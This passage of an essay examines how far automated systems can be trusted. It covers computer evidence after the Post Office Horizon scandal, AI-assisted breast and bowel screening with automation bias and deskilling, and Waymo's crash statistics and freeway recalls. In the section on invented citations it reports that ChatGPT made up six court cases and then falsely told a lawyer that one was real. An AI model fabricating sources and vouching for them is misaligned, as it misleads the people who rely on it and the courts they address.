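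But an independent laboratory could examine the device once instead of 40,000 times. If the examination cost £500,000, that would be £12.50 per driver in the first year. Courts in New Jersey did something like this in the 2000s, when experts reviewed the source code of the state's breath-testing device. In 2008 the state's supreme court accepted the device on conditions that included correcting a programming error that could affect drivers who gave a third sample. A single review could not have justified the same confidence in Horizon, because Fujitsu kept changing the software and its staff could alter the data.

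The British government asked for evidence on reform in early 2025. The Ministry of Justice proposed that reform should cover material that software generates, including the output of AI and accounting systems, and exclude material that a device only records, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Putting breathalysers in the second group is convenient, but their software calculates the alcohol level from sensor readings, so a better reason to exempt them is that they have been tested.

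In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a new version that addressed the objection about cost. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Most text messages and breath tests would presumably have been admitted without argument.

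The Conservative front bench supported abolition, but the justice minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March. Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner, accepted that the minister might be right about the method. Parallel Parliament records that he also cited the minister's comparison with France, where courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. Trials still go ahead in both countries. New court rules on computer evidence have been slow to appear. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect in October, left the parts on expert evidence and hearsay unchanged.

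In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how someone can challenge a system without access to it. That question matters more than who carries the burden of proof. Marshall and colleagues had proposed an answer in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). The party relying on a system would first hand over its records of known errors, software changes and audits. If these raised doubts, that party would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Misra's lawyers could have used such records, whereas a restored section 69 might have given them only another signed assurance. A reasonable compromise would keep the presumption for devices that an independent body has tested, and make disclosure a condition of relying on any other system.

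### Evidence from AI

AI makes a machine's output harder to contest because even the machine's makers may be unable to explain a particular result. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, regard both section 69 and the presumption as outdated, since police now use systems that output probabilities. A face-recognition system can work as designed and still report a likely match with the wrong person. Lawal, Paul and colleagues propose three levels of scrutiny, ranging from light for regulated devices to demanding for complex AI.

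Federal judges in the United States are considering a narrower rule. Courts there already examine an expert's data and methods before a jury hears the expert's opinion. But a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program could present its output without being able to explain it, and nobody can cross-examine the program. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a draft Rule 707 that would hold AI output to the same standards as expert testimony. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain it, and would have to notify the other side in advance.

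The committee has not yet recommended the rule. Some commenters thought it premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that prosecutors were already using AI output without experts. The committee planned a symposium for October 2026, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*. Utah's own rule on machine-generated evidence took effect in March (Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026)). The federal draft once covered "machine-generated" evidence too, but the committee narrowed it to AI because most commenters found the term too broad. The new version would probably not cover ordinary accounting software like Horizon.

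### Invented citations

Lawyers have also misled courts by relying on AI. In a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca, lawyers filed six citations that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. This check was not independent because it relied on the same system that had produced the citations, just as the Royal Majesty's officers plotted positions by hand using data from the faulty receiver. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

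AI-invented material kept appearing in court cases after the fine. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, and by the end of 2025 it contained more than 600 decisions. In many of these cases, people without lawyers had filed the material. The database includes only inventions that somebody noticed, so it does not show how common they are.

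Judges have become stricter. In June 2025, the High Court in London considered a claim in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. It referred the lawyers involved to their regulators and warned that the worst offenders could face prosecution. A month later, a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring anyone and removed three lawyers from a case.

These penalties seem fair because a citation is easy to check. Looking one up takes a few minutes and catches nearly every invented one, so by the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a lawyer should always do it. The opposing side can look it up too. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in June 2025 the appeal court threw out the order. She needed only a public record of past judgments to show that the order was wrong,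 while Castleton and Misra would have needed Fujitsu's private error log.

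## Cancer screening: AI as a second reader and the loss of skill

Castleton and Misra had nothing independent to check Horizon's figures against. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, so that every examination gets an independent check. AI can now do some of this reading, and the results so far are mostly good. But doctors who get used to AI may do worse without it, and the best-known evidence for that comes from bowel examinations.

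### Two readers for every mammogram

In Germany, two radiologists independently read each woman's screening mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist at a consensus conference to decide whether to call her back for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 German screening sites. Among the 201,079 women whose radiologists did not use AI, about 109 in every 1,000 had their mammograms discussed at a consensus conference, and about 38 in every 1,000 were called back. Six of those 38 had breast cancer. The other 32 were false alarms, most of which doctors resolved without a biopsy.

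Two radiologists also miss cancers. Doctors later find some of these as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, two radiologists read the mammograms of 52,872 women without AI. Screening found 262 cancers, and another 93 appeared as interval cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was therefore 262/355, or 73.8%. Sensitivity in Germany's programme was between 69.9% and 71.7% from 2011 to 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. These figures understate how well radiologists read mammograms, because some interval cancers were invisible at the time of screening or had not yet started to grow.

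European guidelines recommend double reading because it finds more cancers, but the gain is fairly small. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. In the Swedish group, about 6.7 women per 1,000 had cancer, and two radiologists found 5.0 of them. By the meta-analysis's figure, one radiologist would have found about 4.5 and missed a third. If the second reader's misses were independent of the first's, the two together would have missed only a third of that third, or 11%, but they missed 26%.

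This calculation is rough because it mixes data from different programmes, but the gap is large. Some cancers are hard for every radiologist to see, just as some parts of a problem were hard for all the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A third radiologist with the same training might therefore add little, and software that tends to miss different cancers could add more.

### Where the AI goes

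Programmes can use AI in several ways, which have very different effects on redundancy:

| Use of AI | Radiologists per mammogram | Effect on redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | One if the AI rates the risk as low, two if high | Removes the second radiologist from most mammograms |
| Second reader | One, plus a discussion if the AI disagrees | Replaces a person with software that may make different mistakes |
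| Third reader | Two | Adds a check and removes nothing |
| Decision support | One or two | Adds a check, but radiologists who see the AI's marks first no longer judge independently |
| Automatic clearance | None if the AI rates the mammogram as normal | Removes every human check on those mammograms |

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, tested AI as a second reader. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. AI alone found about as many as two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

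Replacing the second radiologist with AI creates some new work, because AI and a radiologist disagree more often than two radiologists do. In a simulation with 275,900 past cases, *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that using AI as the second reader would have cut radiologists' workload by 30% to 45%. But it would have raised the share of cases that needed someone to settle a disagreement from 3.3% to 12.3%. Some of that disagreement is useful, since a second reader can correct the first only by disagreeing.

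### The MASAI trial

MASAI is the first randomised trial of AI in a breast-screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to two groups. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, with the software's marks to guide them. About 90% of the mammograms had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

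*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up. The interval-cancer counts below come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

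| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalls without cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers than the comparison group with 44% fewer readings, and raised seven more false alarms. This is impressive given that the system assigned nine in ten mammograms to one radiologist instead of two.

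The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but the difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

Finding 76 more cancers at screening prevented so few interval cancers probably because many of the extra cancers grew slowly. The next screening would have found some of them, so the women who had them started treatment earlier. Others might never have caused harm. Doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and 53 were invasive. Overdiagnosis would also inflate the sensitivity figure, because each harmless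 cancer found at screening counts as a success.

The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Even so, cutting readings by 44% without a detectable loss is reason enough for a programme short of radiologists to adopt AI, and many Swedish regions have begun to do so.

### Routine screening in Germany

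Trials can overstate a technology's benefits because everyone involved is paying attention. Eisemann and colleagues studied the ordinary use of AI in Germany by 119 radiologists, who screened 260,739 women with AI and 201,079 without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled a slightly smaller share of women.

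The radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each mammogram, and the AI group had a higher share of mammograms that the software rated as normal. Before the researchers adjusted for this, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment makes sense, because such mammograms contain fewer cancers, but it more than doubled the estimated benefit. In situ cancers made up more than half of the increase, which again raises the question of overdiagnosis.

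The software tagged some mammograms as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag before they read them. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a second function, called the safety net, displayed an alert and marked the suspicious area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted about half. The accepted alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all those in the AI group. The safety net is well designed because the radiologist commits to an opinion before seeing the software's.

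The "normal" tag is more worrying. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms with the tag, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 20 cancers in mammograms tagged as normal, or one per 7,700. In the control group, where the software rated the mammograms but nobody saw the ratings, radiologists found 25 cancers in those rated as normal, or one per 4,300. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, but the numbers are small, and the radiologists may have used AI for the easier mammograms.

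Either way, the safety net found far more cancers than the tag caused radiologists to miss. The researchers also calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, with 15% fewer recalls. Automatic clearance looks attractive on these figures, but it would remove the only people who could notice if the software began to tag the wrong mammograms.

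### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias is easier to study in an experiment, where researchers can choose when the advice is wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
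|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. Ten correct suggestions should not have reassured them much, because a system that is wrong a quarter of the time will get ten in a row right about one time in 18.

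Sánchez warns against applying these percentages to real screening. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's health depended on the answers. The experiment shows that radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens at work.

In a later study, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers where the AI gave no warning, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors. But its results fit the German figures on the "normal" tag, and suggest that readers treat the lack of a warning as a sign that there is no cancer.

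Training may not solve the problem. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received its ordinary advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. This is a good reason for the two radiologists in double reading to work separately.

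Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that hospitals shouldn't count on doctors' watchfulness to make AI safe. Yet the AI group in MASAI did well. A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose that 100 women have breast cancer, that readers without AI find 74 of the cancers, and that the AI marks 85.

| | Cancers the AI marks (85) | Cancers it misses (15) | Total found |
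|---|---|---|---|
| Readers without AI | 63 | 11 | 74 |
| Readers with AI | 77 | 6 | 83 |

The readers do much worse on the cancers that the AI misses, roughly as the NHS readers did. But the AI misses few cancers, and the gain on the others is larger than the loss.

The balance depends on the AI staying accurate. Suppose a new X-ray machine or a software update reduces the number of cancers the AI marks from 85 to 60 out of 100. If the readers behave as before, they will find 54 of the marked cancers and 16 of the other 40. That total of 70 is lower than they would find without AI. This would be a silent failure like the one on the Royal Majesty, because the software would still produce normal-looking results. Interval cancers would eventually reveal it, but they can take two years to appear. Programmes could find out sooner by testing every update and new machine on mammograms with known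 results.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

Mammography studies mostly compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, a comparison that can't show whether the doctors who use AI get worse at working alone. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, where a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks possible growths on the live video. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

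The AI seems to improve detection, though not everywhere. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in US veterans' hospitals that found gains among endoscopists at every skill level. A three-month trial at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit, and the hospital did not keep the system.

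Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how endoscopists performed without AI after they had started using it. Four Polish centres had introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they had learned to work without AI before the trial.

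Critics have raised several objections:

- **Few endoscopists.** Nineteen people at four centres is a small sample, and many did too few examinations for anyone to measure their individual change. Most did worse after AI arrived, but four did better.
- **Different patients.** The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the detection rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But Poland also suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and these may have differed in ways that nobody recorded.
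- **Missing data on speed.** The researchers did not know how long endoscopists spent looking while they withdrew the camera. If they hurried more in the second period for some other reason, they would have found less.
- **Secondary outcomes.** The average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed at all.

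Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) are only partly right to say, in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, that the secondary outcomes are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Adenomas per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is about the same proportion as the main result. The fall just missed statistical significance because the counts varied so much between patients. The advanced adenomas are better evidence against a serious loss, but they were so rare that the study could have failed to detect a fall of nearly half.

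A greater problem may be that the study's detection rate on days when the AI was on was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before AI arrived. If the AI helped at all, one would expect a higher rate on those days than before, unless the endoscopists had got worse even with help or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would also account for part of the fall on AI-off days.

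Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently. They suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group also used AI on other days and had become less careful without it. That could be true, but Zhou notes that one would have to check each trial's design. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues said they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

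### What happened in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study designed for this question. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 mm or more.

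| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they used AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started.

This is weak evidence against deskilling in the inexperienced group. They did the last phase about 17 months after the first, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase.

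The results for experienced endoscopists are more informative. The uncertainty in the estimate allows for a fall from 28.3% to as low as about 23%, but a fall in proportion to the Polish one would have been to about 22%. The study narrowly rules out a lasting loss of that size, although it counted polyps by size rather than confirmed adenomas. But the AI made no clear difference to these endoscopists while they had it. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case they had no reason to lose skill when it was removed.

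The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish endoscopists were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken performance only while doctors are using it regularly. That fits the Polish team's guess that endoscopists became less focused and less motivated without AI. It also seems more likely than that people with 28 years' practice forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. An earlier laboratory study found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, as though they were waiting for the marks.

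The evidence suggests that routine use of AI may make endoscopists less attentive when it is off, but nobody has shown a lasting loss of skill. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), followed a single centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, although the doctors were gaining experience throughout. These studies provide little evidence about endoscopists who have used AI for every examination for ten years, or who trained with it from the start. A loss like the one Casner found in pilots' mental skills would be most likely in these doctors.

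### A better result with a weaker fallback

A hospital could reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill if patients did better overall. Suppose that AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the pooled trials, and that getting used to it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. If the AI is on for a share *a* of examinations, patients benefit on average when:

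8*a* > 6(1 − *a*)

This is true whenever *a* is above 43%. With AI that works 99% of the time, the average gain is almost the full 8 points, even after subtracting the loss during the remaining 1%. But this assumes that the AI improves detection when it is on. In the Polish centres, the AI was on for about half of the examinations, and the overall detection rate was 24%, lower than before the AI was introduced.

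The calculation also assumes that the AI stays available. If a hospital lost it for good, because of a supplier dispute or a safety recall, its endoscopists would work at the lower detection rate until they regained their skill. The Norwegian results suggest that they might regain it quickly.

Breast-screening programmes may also depend on AI through staffing. A programme that used AI as MASAI did would need 79% more readings from its radiologists to return to double reading. If it had let their numbers shrink to match the lower workload, it could not hire and train replacements in a week, however skilled the remaining radiologists were. A mammogram can usually wait some days for a reader, which gives the programme a safety margin that pilots lack. That margin would cover a short outage of the AI but not its permanent loss.

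van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, object to treating every change in skill as harm. Endoscopists who spend less effort on spotting polyps may spend more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to remove. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with the AI off.

If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, then for every 100 real patients examined without it for practice, about eight more will go home with an adenoma that the endoscopist might have found with AI. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this harm, but doctors may search a recording more carefully than they search a patient on a busy afternoon. Hospitals could use recordings for most of the practice and a small number of real examinations to check that the skill carries over.

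## Driverless cars: how much evidence shows that they are safer than people

The MASAI trial could compare two ways of reading mammograms with about 53,000 women in each group because roughly one woman in 150 had cancer. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before it can estimate its death rate with much confidence. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has driven about that far in American cities without anyone at the wheel. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but there is still too little evidence to be sure whether they have fewer fatal ones. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways.

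### How often people crash

An estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, according to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles or, at an average of 30 miles per hour, one death in about 3 million hours of driving. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives a rate of 0.99 deaths per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2026, though first-quarter rates are usually lower than full-year rates. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a charity that counts deaths somewhat differently, gives 1.12 for the first half of 2026.

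People very rarely make fatal mistakes when they drive. The 2022 essay *Humans are very reliable agents* estimates one fatal mistake in 10 billion decisions, assuming that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. One reader objected that few of these decisions are matters of life and death, and that drivers can correct most bad decisions with the next one. The objection is sound, and it also applies to machines. A car whose software misreads one camera image in 1,000 may still be safe if it reads the next one correctly.

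A fair comparison between people and machines has to allow for several differences:

- **Roads and weather.** On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have an estimated 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A car that drove only in Phoenix would look very safe beside San Francisco's drivers. National figures also include snow, country roads and freeways.
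- **Unreported crashes.** NHTSA estimates that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Companies that run driverless cars must report even slight contact if it causes any damage.
- **Units.** If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company that counts only its own cars' miles needs the second figure. In 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the wrong figure would make a driverless fleet look more than 70% worse than it is.

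### How many miles it takes

Suppose a car has a rate of r deaths per mile, and that each death is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−rn). A tester who has seen no deaths can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is given by:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

To show a death rate below 1.10 per 100 million miles, a company has to drive about 273 million miles without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, got 275 million in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the death rate of the time. They calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Testing flight software this way is impractical, because the failure rate to be shown, one in a billion hours, is about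 300 times lower than the rate of deaths on the road.

| Situation | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| No deaths, people at 1.10 per 100 million miles | 273 million |
| No deaths, people at 0.99 | 303 million |
| One death, people at 1.10 | 431 million |
| Two deaths, people at 1.10 | 572 million |
| Car truly 20% safer than people, deaths as expected | About 6 billion |

A driverless car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing the no-deaths test, which requires driving 273 million miles without a death.

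### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the 32% that go unreported.

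The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals use a standard method for rare events and assume the figures for human drivers are exact, so the true uncertainty is larger.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
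| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, and most of the obvious objections make little difference to them. Without Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be 74%, and the airbag figures include no such allowance. Driverless cars are sometimes empty, which lowers their injury count but not their airbag count, because the airbags in a Waymo inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

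New cars are safer than old ones, which could also make Waymo's driving look safer than it is. In a study of insurance claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The age of the car therefore explains little of the difference.

The human benchmark is less certain than the crash counts. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was fairly similar in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the reduction compared with human drivers was 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles because the estimates for human drivers differed. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and its cities get little snow. It also leaves out cases for which it has not obtained a police report, and serious crashes are few enough that missing records could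 matter. But if three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction in serious crashes would still be about 90%.

Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, which is a reason for caution, but they published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The figures are therefore weak evidence of how the cars would do on a snowy country road. They exclude freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles there to compare.

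### What the record can say about deaths

At the national rate for human drivers, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, it would have been slightly too short to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. They have been involved in at least one. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. Nobody would blame the Waymo, but an analysis that ignores fault has to count the death, which raises the distance needed for 95% confidence to 431 million miles.

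Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to judge deaths separately. As a rough ceiling, if each of its three crashes in the most serious category had killed one person, the rate would be 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human rate. City streets differ from the national mix of roads, so this is little evidence that the two rates are equal, but it makes a death rate far above the human one unlikely.

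A lower death rate is also plausible because people often die in crashes that involve speeding, drink or distraction, which Waymo's cars avoid. In a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the simulation covered only crashes that human drivers had, and the software could still kill someone in a way that no human driver would.

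### Failures that crash rates miss

On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests had arrived faster than its staff could answer. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

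A system can have ample staff on every ordinary day and still fail like this. Suppose, for illustration, that 900 cars each need a minute of help once every three hours. On average, five need it at the same moment, so a team of 20 has a safety factor of 4. If a power cut means each car needs help every five minutes, 180 will need it at once. The company could test its cars for years without discovering this problem, because they normally need help at different times.

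Unlike an airliner, a driverless car can stop when something goes wrong. Stopping usually protects the passenger, but it can endanger other people. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*, which adds that such delays rarely appear in federal crash data.

Waymo has also recalled its cars several times. A recall of a driverless fleet usually means the company changes the software or restricts where the cars can go.

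| Recall | Fault | What Waymo did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | Updated the software |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | Restricted driving in bad weather and updated maps while it worked on a fix |
| July 2026 | Entering construction zones on freeways | Updated the software |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway driving while it worked on a fix |
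| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | Updated the software |

The freeway problem took the longest to emerge fully. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes how six cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, began to return to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June.

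The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The next day another car drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November. A spokesman for the state's motor vehicle department told KQED that the repeated incursions were an "imminent hazard" because there were workers and equipment in the closed lanes (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places where it had used them (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

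*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the incidents at the California construction site caused no collisions or injuries. The same was true of all 11 closed-lane incidents since October. This is somewhat reassuring, but with only 11 incidents, the true collision rate in such incidents could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence, and a car at freeway speed could kill several workers at once.

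California was right not to allow freeway driving on the basis of the cars' good record on city streets. That record includes no freeway miles, and Waymo can provide most of its service without freeways. The state applied what Lee and See call functional specificity when it barred freeway driving but still allowed driving on city streets.

### One program in thousands of cars

Thousands of Waymo's cars run the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. By contrast, when a human driver misreads a road sign, the driver in the next street is no more likely to do the same.

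NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the school-bus fault to a single software release. Waymo had long programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles, apparently without trouble. In August 2025 it released a version that predicted other road users' movements differently. With it, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus still had its stop sign out. Waymo installed the version in most of its fleet in mid-September and recorded the first such incident on 22 September. By mid-November, its cars had received 12 traffic citations for the fault.

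Shared software also makes faults much faster to correct. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in 13 days. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a garage, and many never do. Human drivers have no comparable update, since each new driver has to learn the same lessons again.

But a quick correction works only if engineers understand the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported on 9 November that NHTSA was examining whether the school-bus update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. An update can also introduce a new fault, as the August version did.

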